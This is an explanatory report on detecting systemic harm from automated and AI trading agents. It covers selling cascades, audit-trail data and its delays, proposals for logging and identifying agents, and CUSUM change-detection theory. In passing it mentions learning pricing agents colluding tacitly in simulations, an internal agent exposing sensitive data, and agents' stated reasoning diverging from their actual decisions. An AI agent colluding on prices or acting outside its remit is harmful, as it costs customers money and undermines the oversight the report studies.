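# Detecting systemic harm in automated markets at machine speed: what monitoring can and cannot catch

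## Automated markets and the harms that arise in them

In an automated market, software makes most of the decisions to buy, sell or set prices. Stock and futures exchanges have worked this way for years, crypto exchanges have done so almost from the start, and many online shops now let programs set their prices. Regulators, exchanges and trading firms watch these markets for signs of harm, and any system or body that does so is a monitor. Monitoring is difficult partly because programs act faster than people can follow, and partly because some harm comes from the way many programs interact, even when none of them is faulty.

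### A sell order that meets few buyers

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of all standing offers to buy and sell with the price and quantity of each. Many bids (offers to buy) come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the small gap between the two prices. Their offers supply much of a market's liquidity, the amount people can trade quickly without moving the price much.

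Suppose a share has a best bid of $100, and a fund's program sends an order to sell 2,000 shares at whatever price it can get. On an ordinary day the book holds bids for 3,000 shares at $100, and the whole order sells at that price. But if market makers have turned cautious, the book might hold bids for only 300 shares at $100, 500 at $99.90, 400 at $99.50 and 800 at $97. The exchange's software matches the order with the highest bids first and works down until the order is filled. The fund gets an average of $98.68 a share, and the last trade takes place at $97, a fall of 3%, though nothing about the company has changed.

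Latency is the delay between an event in the market and a participant's response to it. If the fund's program sends the order in four pieces of 500 shares, any market maker's program whose latency is shorter than the gap between pieces can cancel its bids before the next piece arrives. Market makers have good reason to do this when a seller plainly has more to sell. Fewer buyers then remain for the later pieces than the book showed at the start.

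### Fixed rules and learning agents

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out market actions on someone's behalf. The simplest agents follow a fixed rule, such as "sell if the price falls 3% below yesterday's close". Anyone who knows the rule can work out in advance what the agent will do at any price.

An AI agent makes its choices with a learned model. The developer supplies an objective, such as profit after costs, along with past data or practice runs. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its choices score well. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so people mostly learn what the agent does by running it. Some AI agents keep adjusting while they trade, so a test from March may not predict their behavior in June very well.

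Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, divides financial automation into three generations by how much of the work the software does. The first two, algorithmic finance and machine-learning finance, automated narrow rules and predictions. The third, agentic finance, extends to whole workflows, from gathering information to executing a decision. Gong argues that the effect on markets depends less on how intelligent any one model is than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern their agents. The paper is mainly conceptual, and Gong states that its small empirical part does not validate the full model. The invented sale above fits the argument, since its programs needed no intelligence to move the price by 3%.

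### How harm arises when every agent works as intended

Suppose a second fund has set its program to sell once the share is down 3%, a common and sensible way to limit a loss. The trade at $97 triggers a sale that pushes the price to $95, where a third fund's program has a similar instruction. Each program follows its owner's instructions, but together they cause a slump that none of the owners wanted. This is emergent harm, which is produced by the interaction of many agents and may not be visible in any one of them. It becomes systemic harm when it spreads past the parties to the original trades, whether within the market or beyond it. For example, a lender may demand more collateral because the share it holds as security has dropped.

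In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain that errors that would be acceptable in isolation can compound in a network of agents, and that systems that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops. Markets have a further problem of their own, which is that successful cooperation between agents is a failure, because the public wants them to compete. Hammond and colleagues also point out that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with each other.

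Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) likewise argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well, so people have to assess the whole system separately. They define emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the individual components. The selling cascade does not meet this strict definition, because someone with every fund's instructions and the full order book could have calculated it in advance. In practice nobody has both, since the exchange has the orders but not the instructions behind them, and each fund knows only its own instructions. The market may therefore be unsafe even if a monitor inspects every agent individually and passes them all.

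The same mechanism might also operate in retail banking. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese news report on the limits that Wall Street firms place on outside AI agents, describes a dispute over whether AI money assistants could cause a new sort of bank run. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September 2026 that they could. Each assistant would compare interest rates around the clock and move its owner's cash out of a current account, which pays about 0.1% on average in the United States, into one that pays between 3.3% and 5%. Every customer would gain, but the banks would lose the cheap deposits that fund their loans. Charlie Scharf, chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the worry completely overblown, because better rates have long been on offer and customers can already switch online quickly.

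The disagreement is about why customers leave their money where it is. Scharf is right if they do so for convenience and would continue even with an assistant. But if they stay because comparing accounts is a chore, an assistant would remove that chore, and they might leave even though easy switching hasn't prompted them to do so yet. The run Sløk describes has not happened, so for now both positions rest on assumptions about customers' habits.

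### Four kinds of harm

The harms that concern a monitor differ most in how fast they develop and how visible they are while they do.

Sudden price collapses take seconds to minutes. A flash crash is a steep price fall that largely reverses within minutes. The best-known case is the Flash Crash in American markets on 6 May 2010. Everyone can see the price drop, but by the time a person has understood it, many of the damaging trades are over. People who sold near the bottom do not get their money back when the price recovers.

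Sustained overpricing lasts for weeks to years. It can come from tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level by adjusting to one another without any agreement. Researchers have produced this in simulations with learning programs that never communicate. The prices are visible and look stable, but nobody can directly observe the lower prices that competition would have brought, and customers keep paying the difference.

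Hidden similarity between agents can build up for years without affecting prices. Separate agents may behave alike because they share a model, training data or a provider, which is known as common-model dependence. In quiet times, their small trades are hard to pick out among everyone else's, but under stress the agents may all sell at once. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the British financial system, examined in November 2026 what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information.

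The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator, surveyed firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the reported relationships with such providers. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article on how much authority financial firms give to AI. These figures are better evidence that firms could fail together than that they would trade alike, because two banks can run quite different models on computers rented from the same company, but an outage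 would still hit both.

That leaves harms that no rule yet describes. Price manipulation has a legal definition and a crash has a threshold, so a monitor can look for them. Sløk's deposit run, if it came, would break no trading rule and match no existing alarm. In *AI in Capital Markets*, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, asks whether further legal means to act would be appropriate if interactions between models disrupt the orderly working of a market. How fast such harms develop is unknown. Darius and colleagues allow for both sudden catastrophe and slow erosion, and give social media's gradual effect on political polarisation as an example of erosion.

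The table compares these time scales with human ones. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button in response to an expected signal, and far longer to work out what an unexpected signal means.

| What happens | How long it takes | Room for a person to respond |
|---|---|---|
| A fast trading program responds to a price change | Millionths to thousandths of a second | None; a human reflex takes at least 250 times as long |
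| A person reacts to an expected signal | About a quarter of a second | – |
| A person reads the screens and forms a judgement | Minutes, often more | – |
| Sudden price collapse | Seconds to minutes | Enough for a reflex, seldom for a judgement |
| Sustained overpricing | Weeks to years | Ample, once somebody notices |
| Hidden similarity between agents | Unseen for months or years, then seconds to days under stress | Ample before the stress, little during it |
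| Harm that no rule yet describes | Unknown | Unknown |

### The ways a monitor can be wrong

To raise an alarm, a monitor must compare new data with a baseline, its description of normal activity. For the invented share, the baseline might be the usual quantity of bids within 1% of the best price. The monitor raises an alarm when the actual quantity drops far enough below that.

A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm raised when no harm is under way. A monitor might raise one when bids are thin only because it is the afternoon before a public holiday. A missed event is a harmful event for which no alarm comes in time to limit the harm. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the start of a harmful pattern and the alarm. A monitor with a five-minute delay misses a two-minute crash, even if it identifies the crash perfectly. The same delay would be more than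 fast enough for overpricing, where an alarm several months late could still save customers money.

The base rate is how often the harmful event occurs among the periods or cases examined. People tend to leave it out when they judge a monitor, though it can matter more than anything else about the design. Suppose a certain type of crash happens on one trading day in a thousand, and a monitor catches every such crash but gives a false alarm on one ordinary day in a hundred. Over a thousand days, it will produce one true alarm and about ten false ones. With about ten in eleven alarms false, the person on duty may start ignoring them after a few months.

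### How far AI agents had entered markets by late 2026

Programs with fixed rules, and some with learned models, have long traded at high speed. Whether newer AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, now do so too is a separate question. For regulated finance, the evidence on that question is mostly consistent.

The British survey gives the clearest count of firms using AI agents. It drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 answered the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT. Most of this use was decision support. Agents could execute actions within predefined rules at 46% of firms, needed human approval for certain actions at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming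 year. The results are self-reported, and the regulators present them as evidence about the participants rather than the whole industry. Counting firms also doesn't measure trading volume. If one of the 2% were a very large trader, its agents could matter more than all the rest.

Other reports are consistent with the low figure. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades alone, according to 凤凰网, which relays a Financial Times story of 13 November. A week later, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, while their managers have an interest in the opposite one. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, a markets executive raises the possibility of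 replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager.

In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. For current use, she cites *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, an industry-led standards body. Lambert (2026), in *AI in Markets*, summarises the review similarly: firms have embedded AI in their processes, but it does not yet operate autonomously in market-facing roles. Breeden's evidence for rapid change is about AI capability. The length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and roughly every four months by 2024.

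Breeden's figures concern what agents can do, while the traders' reasons concern what firms will permit, which so far is much less. That could change. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous, adaptive agents to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop, and if one trading house showed a profit from such agents, caution would start to cost its rivals money. There are early signs of movement in the United States. In July, Almazora (2026) reported in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that large banks had begun to give agents real jobs, some of them in trading and treasury. Gong's near-term forecast is "bounded autonomy", with agents working as supervised assistants and as tightly limited parts of the execution process. That seems about right on the evidence of late 2026, though it would be rash to rely on it for more than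 a year or two.

In commerce, too, Breeden found in June that people still made the purchases and that shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, although technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate purchasing.

Surveys of firms cover only the agents that firms deploy themselves, so they miss those that customers bring. 财联社 reported that the broker Charles Schwab, which held $13.3 trillion of client assets at the end of September, told investors in October that it was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to log in on customers' behalf. Schwab plans a controlled channel through which outside models could read balances and research but not transfer money. Citigroup does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not admit just any outside agent, since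 there might be thousands.

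## What data a monitor can see

A monitor can compare activity with a baseline only if somebody has recorded that activity and will share the record. Charles Schwab has a similar problem, since it can block an outside agent only if it can tell the agent's login from the customer's. Stock markets keep unusually full records, but even the most complete of these arrives days after the trading.

### One order, from decision to database

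Suppose the invented fund's program, which sells 2,000 shares in four pieces of 500, decides to sell at 10:00 on a trading day in New York. At this point, the data behind the decision exist only on the computers of the fund or its software supplier. Investment firms must keep certain records of their orders, but no rule requires them to send the program's workings to a central database, so regulators who want to see those workings have to ask for them.

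A few thousandths of a second later, the fund's broker receives the first piece. The broker's log shows the account, the share, the quantity, any price limit, the time of arrival and the exchange the order goes to next. The broker can read all this immediately and stop the order before it leaves. But if the fund is also selling through a second broker, neither broker knows about the other's part of the sale.

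An exchange's software puts every order it receives into a single sequence, so there is no doubt about which came first. The exchange's surveillance staff can follow orders, cancellations and trades as they happen, and can see which member firm sent each one. They cannot see the same detail for other venues. FINRA (2026), the American brokers' self-regulatory body, counted 29 exchanges, roughly 40 alternative trading systems and hundreds of brokers that fill customers' orders from their own holdings. More than 40% of share trading takes place away from the exchanges.

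The Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), a tool used by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, covers more venues. It collects the public feed of best prices and trades and the more detailed feeds that exchanges sell. An analyst using MIDAS could see the bids for the share disappear and the price drop to $97, but not that the four sales came from one fund. The SEC acknowledged in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) that even combined feeds don't let regulators follow an order from origin to execution or cancellation.

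Brokers and exchanges report to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) each time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Each firm uses its own identifier for the order, so the CAT's operator, a subsidiary of FINRA, links these identifiers and gives the linked records a single number. The CAT also has a code for each customer, so an analyst could find a fund's sales even if they went through two brokers.

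This process takes several days. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, and the operator tells them about errors by noon. Regulators can read the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day. Firms have until 8 a.m. on the third day to send corrections, and the corrected, linked records are due at 8 a.m. on the sixth.

| Record | What it covers | Clock precision | When regulators can read it | Main gap |
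|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's own log | Orders from that broker's customers | Within 50 milliseconds of official time | On request | Orders sent through other brokers |
| Exchange's surveillance feed | All orders and trades on that exchange | Within 100 microseconds | Exchange staff at once, others on request | Other venues, and usually the final customer |
| MIDAS | Public and paid-for price feeds for shares | That of the exchanges' clocks | The feeds are live | Who placed an order, and its route |
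| CAT | Reported events for American shares and listed options | That of the reporting firm's clock | Raw data on day two, linked data on day six | Futures, crypto and customers' names |

Clock errors can make trades appear in the wrong order. Even a timestamp with nine decimal places can be wrong, because a clock can count in tiny units and still be set to the wrong time. Under a rule that the SEC proposed in November 2026, firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, and those used only for manual orders and allocation reports within one second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two brokers could both comply while their clocks differed by 100 milliseconds, long enough for a program with a latency of one millisecond to respond a hundred times. If one fund's sale set off another's through a different broker,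 the brokers' records might show the second sale first. An exchange's sequence would establish the correct order only if both orders went to the same exchange.

### Why the complete record cannot raise an alarm in time

If the share collapses at 10:00 and recovers by 10:02, the raw CAT data become available 46 hours after the collapse began, and the linked data almost six days after. No detector, including any AI tool the supervisors use, can make up for this delay.

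Much of the delay comes from linking the records. If a broker reports a wrong identifier, the exchange's record of the sale can't be traced to its origin until the broker corrects the error. Faster linking would require thousands of firms to send accurate reports while they were still trading. In September 2025 the SEC instead relaxed the requirements for linking orders on the day after the trade, to save money (Morrison Foerster, *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements*). A group of trading firms had asked for longer timelines that June.

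Even the finished chains of order records are missing some links. Brokers often combine several customers' orders into one larger order, and Learn Laws' *SEC Extends Temporary Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Requirements* (2026) reports that firms have until 31 January 2028 to supply some of the links between the customers' orders and the combined order.

Completeness matters much more to an investigation than a week's delay. After the 2010 Flash Crash, regulators found that they could not fully reconstruct the order books from the existing audit trails. FINRA's audit trail did not directly receive orders and trades on exchanges, so FINRA had to get them from each exchange and convert them to a common format. The SEC's rule release in the Federal Register (2012), which created the CAT through Rule 613, described a more basic gap in that regulators could not always tell when two sets of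 orders came from the same customer.

FINRA now uses the CAT to look for manipulation such as spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders they intend to cancel. Investigators need records of the cancelled orders to prove spoofing, but the older "blue sheets" system, through which regulators request trading records from brokers, covers only executed trades.

The CAT also suits harms that develop slowly, because an analyst looking for funds that have begun to trade alike can wait six days for the data. But cost-saving changes approved in March 2026 allow the exchanges to delete CAT data after three years, and option market makers' quotes after six months. If funds' trading became similar over five years, the data from the first two years could be deleted before the end, unless the monitor kept its own summaries.

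An alarm for sudden collapses has to run on live data, which means exchange feeds and brokers' own systems. Old CAT records can still help by giving the monitor a better baseline for normal trading. But on the day of a collapse, no one can see both the whole market and the customers behind the trades.

### Scale, cost and legal position of the CAT

The plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) that the SEC approved in 2016 included an estimate of about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT received 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. Some of the growth came from options quotes, whose median daily number rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

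Costs have also grown, though less than the volume. The SEC expected the system to cost $55.8 million a year, but the original 2025 budget was more than $248 million. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, or roughly $1 per million events at the 2024 volume. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports that building the system has already cost over $500 million.

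Who should pay for the CAT has been in dispute for years. A federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement in 2025. The exchanges and FINRA jointly own CAT LLC, the company that runs the CAT, and its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) assumed no income. Its $119 million reserve would have run out by the end of September 2026. On 16 March the SEC approved a new arrangement, under which the exchanges and FINRA, the buyers' brokers and the sellers' brokers each pay a third. The brokers' fees end on 31 March 2028. Opponents challenged the new arrangement in court within about a week, and a separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's power to require the CAT.

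On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, run the CAT itself and fund it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data. FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and Citadel had supported funding through Congress, so the industry may not strongly oppose the proposal, but the database would then depend on how much money Congress chose to provide.

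In January 2026 the SEC ended the CAT's collection of customers' names, addresses and years of birth to protect their privacy. The CAT still records the customer code. To create it, the broker converts the customer's social security or tax number into another number, and a separate system converts that again, so the CAT never holds the original. An investigator can use the code to follow one unnamed customer across brokers, then ask the brokers for a name. This works less well for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents at different brokers and end up with several codes.

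The American Securities Association, a trade group that has led the opposition, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The objection gained force in July, when *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reported on an investigation into leaked SEC case files.

### Blockchains, shops and agents that trade with each other

A public blockchain is a shared ledger that anyone, including a monitor, can read without permission. It shows the amount of every transaction and the addresses that sent and received it. New entries come in batches, about every ten minutes on Bitcoin and within seconds on faster chains. The order within a batch may not match the order in which people sent their transactions, so it is hard to tell from the ledger which program responded to which.

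The larger difficulty is identifying who owns a blockchain address. One trader can create a thousand addresses. A crypto exchange may also keep a million customers' coins at a handful of addresses and record trades between those customers only in its private database. Analysts group addresses that seem to have the same owner, for instance because one transaction spends from both, but these inferences can be wrong. An investigator may therefore see every step of a transfer without learning who made it, whereas blue sheets include traders' names but not cancelled orders.

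Retail pricing has no shared record of either kind. A shop's prices are public, and a monitor can collect them with a program that visits the site every hour. The program will miss changes between visits and discounts that only some customers see. The shop or its software supplier holds the records of how much was sold at each price, what the goods cost the shop, and which rule or model set the price. A competition authority can demand these records once it has opened a case, but it needs some reason to open one. It would also need the sales and cost data to estimate the competitive price.

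Commerce between AI agents is harder still to observe. If a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent and pays through a third firm, each company sees only part of the transaction. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the deployer, the company that runs an agent for its users, generally has access to everything the agent does, while an outside service sees only the activity that involves it. A monitor looking for collusion would want to know which offers the agents refused, but probably only the two deployers can see them.

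### Proposals to make AI agents visible

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they propose three ways to get it. An agent identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. An activity log records what the agent received and did. Real-time monitoring analyses the activity as it happens. They assess how much each measure reveals and how intrusive it is, and they call for more study before anyone adopts the measures.

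The main choice with an identifier is how much information to put in it, and none of the three options here requires the owner's name. A label that says only "AI agent" would let an exchange count orders from such agents. A lasting serial number would let a monitor follow one agent across several venues, much as the customer code does in the CAT. The name of the underlying model would let a monitor see, for example, that 40 apparently separate sellers run on the same model, which is relevant to common-model dependence.

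An identifier is useful only if agents carry it, and a dishonest operator has every reason to leave it off or copy somebody else's. The service an agent connects to therefore has to refuse agents without a valid identifier, which is close to what Schwab plans with its controlled channel. Agents can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues note that there is no established method for determining when this has happened. An identifier might therefore cover only the original agent while the agents it started did the trading.

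The choice in logging is mostly about how much detail to record. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Storing every model call, reasoning step and tool use would cost too much, so they suggest recording less in general and more where the stakes are high. They cite network security, where firms may log one data packet in a thousand. Orders shouldn't be sampled this way, because the sample would have only about a 0.4% chance of including at least one of the fund's four sales. It would make more sense to keep every order and economise on the reasoning steps, which take up far more space.

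Real-time monitoring is the most expensive of the three. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines it as automated tracking of an agent's behaviour that flags anomalies and then either stops the agent or calls in a person. The need for it depends on how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone and what the agent can do. The report classes starting a financial transaction as irreversible, which strengthens the case for monitoring payments this way. Such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and poor calibration leads to either too many alerts for people to handle or missed critical failures.

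The computing needed for monitoring may be manageable. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing for one of its real-time safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what looked risky. However, that check screens a model's answers for forbidden content, whereas a harmful trade can look ordinary by itself.

This is also the chief weakness of the Partnership's approach as protection against systemic harm. The approach focuses on agents that fail to meet their users' goals, and the selling cascade involved no such agents. To catch a cascade, somebody would have to combine the data from all the agents during the selling.

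#### Privacy and the concentration of power

People object to combining the data. An agent's log may contain its owner's income, debts, purchases and private messages, and Chan and colleagues accept that deployers may decline to store some of this out of respect for users. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a common log format should have privacy built in from the start, with limits on what firms record, who may read it and how long they keep it. The CAT's customer codes suggest that this can work, although investigators now need a separate request for each name. It also seems better to build privacy in early, since the SEC spent six years removing personal data from a system designed to collect it.

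The objection about power is harder to answer. If a few deployers run most agents, they will hold records of a large part of commerce, including their rivals' customers. One answer is to leave each log with the firm that made it and let regulators request what they need. American regulators worked that way before the CAT, and the SEC says assembling the pieces was slow and prone to error. Another answer is to give the records to a public body. FINRA recommends this for the CAT, arguing that the SEC is a single, non-commercial entity. But this replaces a worry about companies with one about government surveillance, which the American Securities Association already raises against the CAT.

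A market monitor could perhaps avoid the worst of these problems by requesting less data. To learn whether one model accounts for a large part of the selling, it needs frequent totals from each deployer but not individual customers' logs. Totals would not be enough to investigate a particular fraud, so regulators would still want access to the logs in some cases.

Some engineers would rather restrict agents than watch them, for example by capping their spending or confining them to a closed environment. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that such limits work for failures people can predict, and monitoring is for the others. There is a good case for using both in markets, because a spending cap on each agent does not limit what ten thousand agents can do together.

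#### What exists in 2026

RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists more than a dozen commercial products for tracking what a company's own AI systems do. Payment companies have also begun to build identifiers for agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets a shop check a digital signature to confirm that a visiting agent is recognised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, adds a signed record of what the user authorised.

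Nothing joins these records together. Srikumar and Nguyen wrote in July 2026 that no mature infrastructure existed to monitor agents at the scale firms were deploying them. They were still calling for a shared format that would show which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it read. Detection can be slow even inside one well-equipped company. In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

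### What order data leave out

Suppose five funds sell the same share within a second during the next slump. One has hit its loss limit, one has to repay a lender, one has received bad news about the company, and two use the same AI model, which has misread a headline. The CAT would show five customers, five sales and the route of each. It has no field for the reason for a sale or the AI model used, so an analyst could not tell from the orders alone which sales followed real news and which followed the misread headline.

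Order data also omit orders that firms could have placed but didn't. If a market maker cancels its bids, the data record the cancellations, but if its program stops placing new bids, there is nothing to record. The monitor can detect that the order book is thinner than usual, but the data don't show which firms are holding back orders or why.

When an AI agent writes out its reasoning, the text is useful evidence of why it made a trade, though it need not match what actually determined the decision. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls for monitoring such text for signs of unsafe plans. Many trading models, however, produce only numbers. To find out why one of those models sold, somebody would have to rerun it several times with slightly different inputs. That is possible only if the fund has kept the original inputs and the exact version of the model.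 If the model keeps learning, that version may have been replaced before the CAT's linked records are ready.

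## How fast an alarm can be without too many false ones

Even with a live and complete feed, a monitor has to decide when the data have departed from the baseline. Market data fluctuate constantly, so one odd reading means little, but waiting for more readings takes time. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1920s, at first for factory inspection, and now call the problem quickest change detection. In the standard setting, their theory gives a minimum delay for any chosen rate of false alarms, which no method, including AI, can beat on the same data.

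### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a monitor of the invented share measures once a second how far the quantity of bids near the best price is below its usual level. The shortfall is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the readings normally scatter. On ordinary days the readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0, and in the first stage of a slump they centre on 1. A reading of 1.5 is more likely in that first stage than on an ordinary day, but ordinary trading produces a reading at least that high about every 15 seconds.

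The oldest method, which Walter Shewhart published in the 1920s, raises an alarm the first time a single reading passes a fixed limit. It ignores earlier readings and can be very slow to detect small changes (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). It would take about 55 readings on average to detect the slump with a limit that allows one false alarm per 1,000 readings.

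CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954, needs only about 10, because it keeps a running total of the evidence. It works like this:

1. The designers choose two probability distributions for the readings, f₀ for ordinary times and f₁ for the harmful pattern.
2. For each new reading x, the program computes a score, ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), called the log-likelihood ratio. The score is positive if the reading is more likely under the harmful pattern and negative if it is more likely in ordinary times.
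3. The program adds the score to a running total W. If W drops below zero, the program resets it to zero.
4. When W reaches a threshold h, the program raises an alarm.

For the invented share, the score is x − 0.5. The table shows ten made-up readings, with h set at 3 and the slump starting at the sixth reading.

| Reading | Shortfall x | Score x − 0.5 | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
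| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 6 (slump begins) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.8, alarm |

Five readings in a row that mostly deviate in the same direction are enough to trigger the alarm, even though none of them is unusual by itself. Ordinary trading reaches even the highest of them, 2.0, about once every 44 seconds.

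The reset keeps earlier ordinary trading from delaying the alarm. An ordinary reading scores −0.5 on average, so without the reset an hour of ordinary trading would take the total down to about −1,800. A slump would then have to last another hour just to bring the total back to zero.

### What fewer false alarms cost

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. Two short formulas describe the exchange.

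The mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h readings, where e is about 2.718. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that he treated CUSUM as a collection of one-sided tests. A new test starts at each reading and raises an alarm if the readings from then on become e^h times likelier under the harmful pattern than under ordinary trading. If trading is ordinary, the chance that a given test ever raises an alarm is at most 1 in e^h. The bound on the mean time follows because only one test starts per reading.

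Once the harm has begun, the average score of a reading is D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the harmful pattern from the ordinary one. D measures how much evidence each reading supplies. The total has to reach h and gains about D per reading, so the delay is about h/D readings. For normally distributed data whose mean shifts by θ standard deviations, D is θ²/2.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to text from language models to find where they begin to make things up, and it explains the formula in the same way. It measures evidence in units called nats. A monitor that allows one false alarm per γ readings has to collect ln γ nats before it raises an alarm. The signals in that study provide about 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of one), seven times as much as a shift of one standard deviation would.

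For the slump in the invented share, D is 0.5. To allow one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the designers set h at ln 1,000, or 6.9, and the delay is 6.9/0.5, or about 14 readings. For one false alarm per million, h is 13.8 and the delay is about 28 readings. Cutting false alarms by a factor of a thousand therefore only doubles the delay.

Weak signals take much longer to detect. If the shift is 0.1 standard deviations, D is only 0.005, and limiting false alarms to one per million readings means a delay of about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes at one reading a second. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) plot a simulated series with a shift of this size halfway through, and it is too small to see in the plot. A related algorithm, which raised its alarm once the probability of a change reached 80%, took about 500 readings after the shift to detect it.

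These formulas are somewhat conservative, because e^h is only a lower limit on the time to a false alarm. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) calculates the thresholds that give exactly the desired false-alarm rate, and the resulting delays.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Readings per false alarm | Delay by the formula | Delay calculated by Moustakides and colleagues |
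|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 18 | 15 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 28 | – |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 243 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 605 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,800 | – |

The formula slightly overestimates the delay for a large shift and can give a delay several times too long for a small one. An approximation by David Siegmund, which Moustakides and colleagues call fairly accurate for small shifts, gives about 1,500 readings instead of 2,800. That is still 25 minutes, far too slow for a flash crash.

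### Why another rule would not be much faster

In 1971 Lorden proposed measuring delay by its average in the worst case, when the harm begins at the worst moment and follows what *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) calls the "worst possible data". He proved that as false alarms become rarer, the ratio between CUSUM's delay and the lowest possible delay approaches one. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the lowest possible delay on this measure at every rate of false alarms.

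Planning for the worst case makes sense in a market because a manipulator may be able to choose the worst moment to start. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a later result by Moustakides, which shows that Lorden's measure gives the delay against an opponent who sees the same data as the monitor and chooses when to begin. A manipulator who buys the exchange's feeds is in roughly that position, and would do best to start when the running total is at zero. The manipulator gains little from this timing. With a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and one false alarm per 10,000 readings, the delay is 605 readings if the change starts at the worst moment and 531 if it comes long after monitoring began. The Shiryaev-Roberts rule, which is the best one for such late changes, reduces the 531 only to 516.

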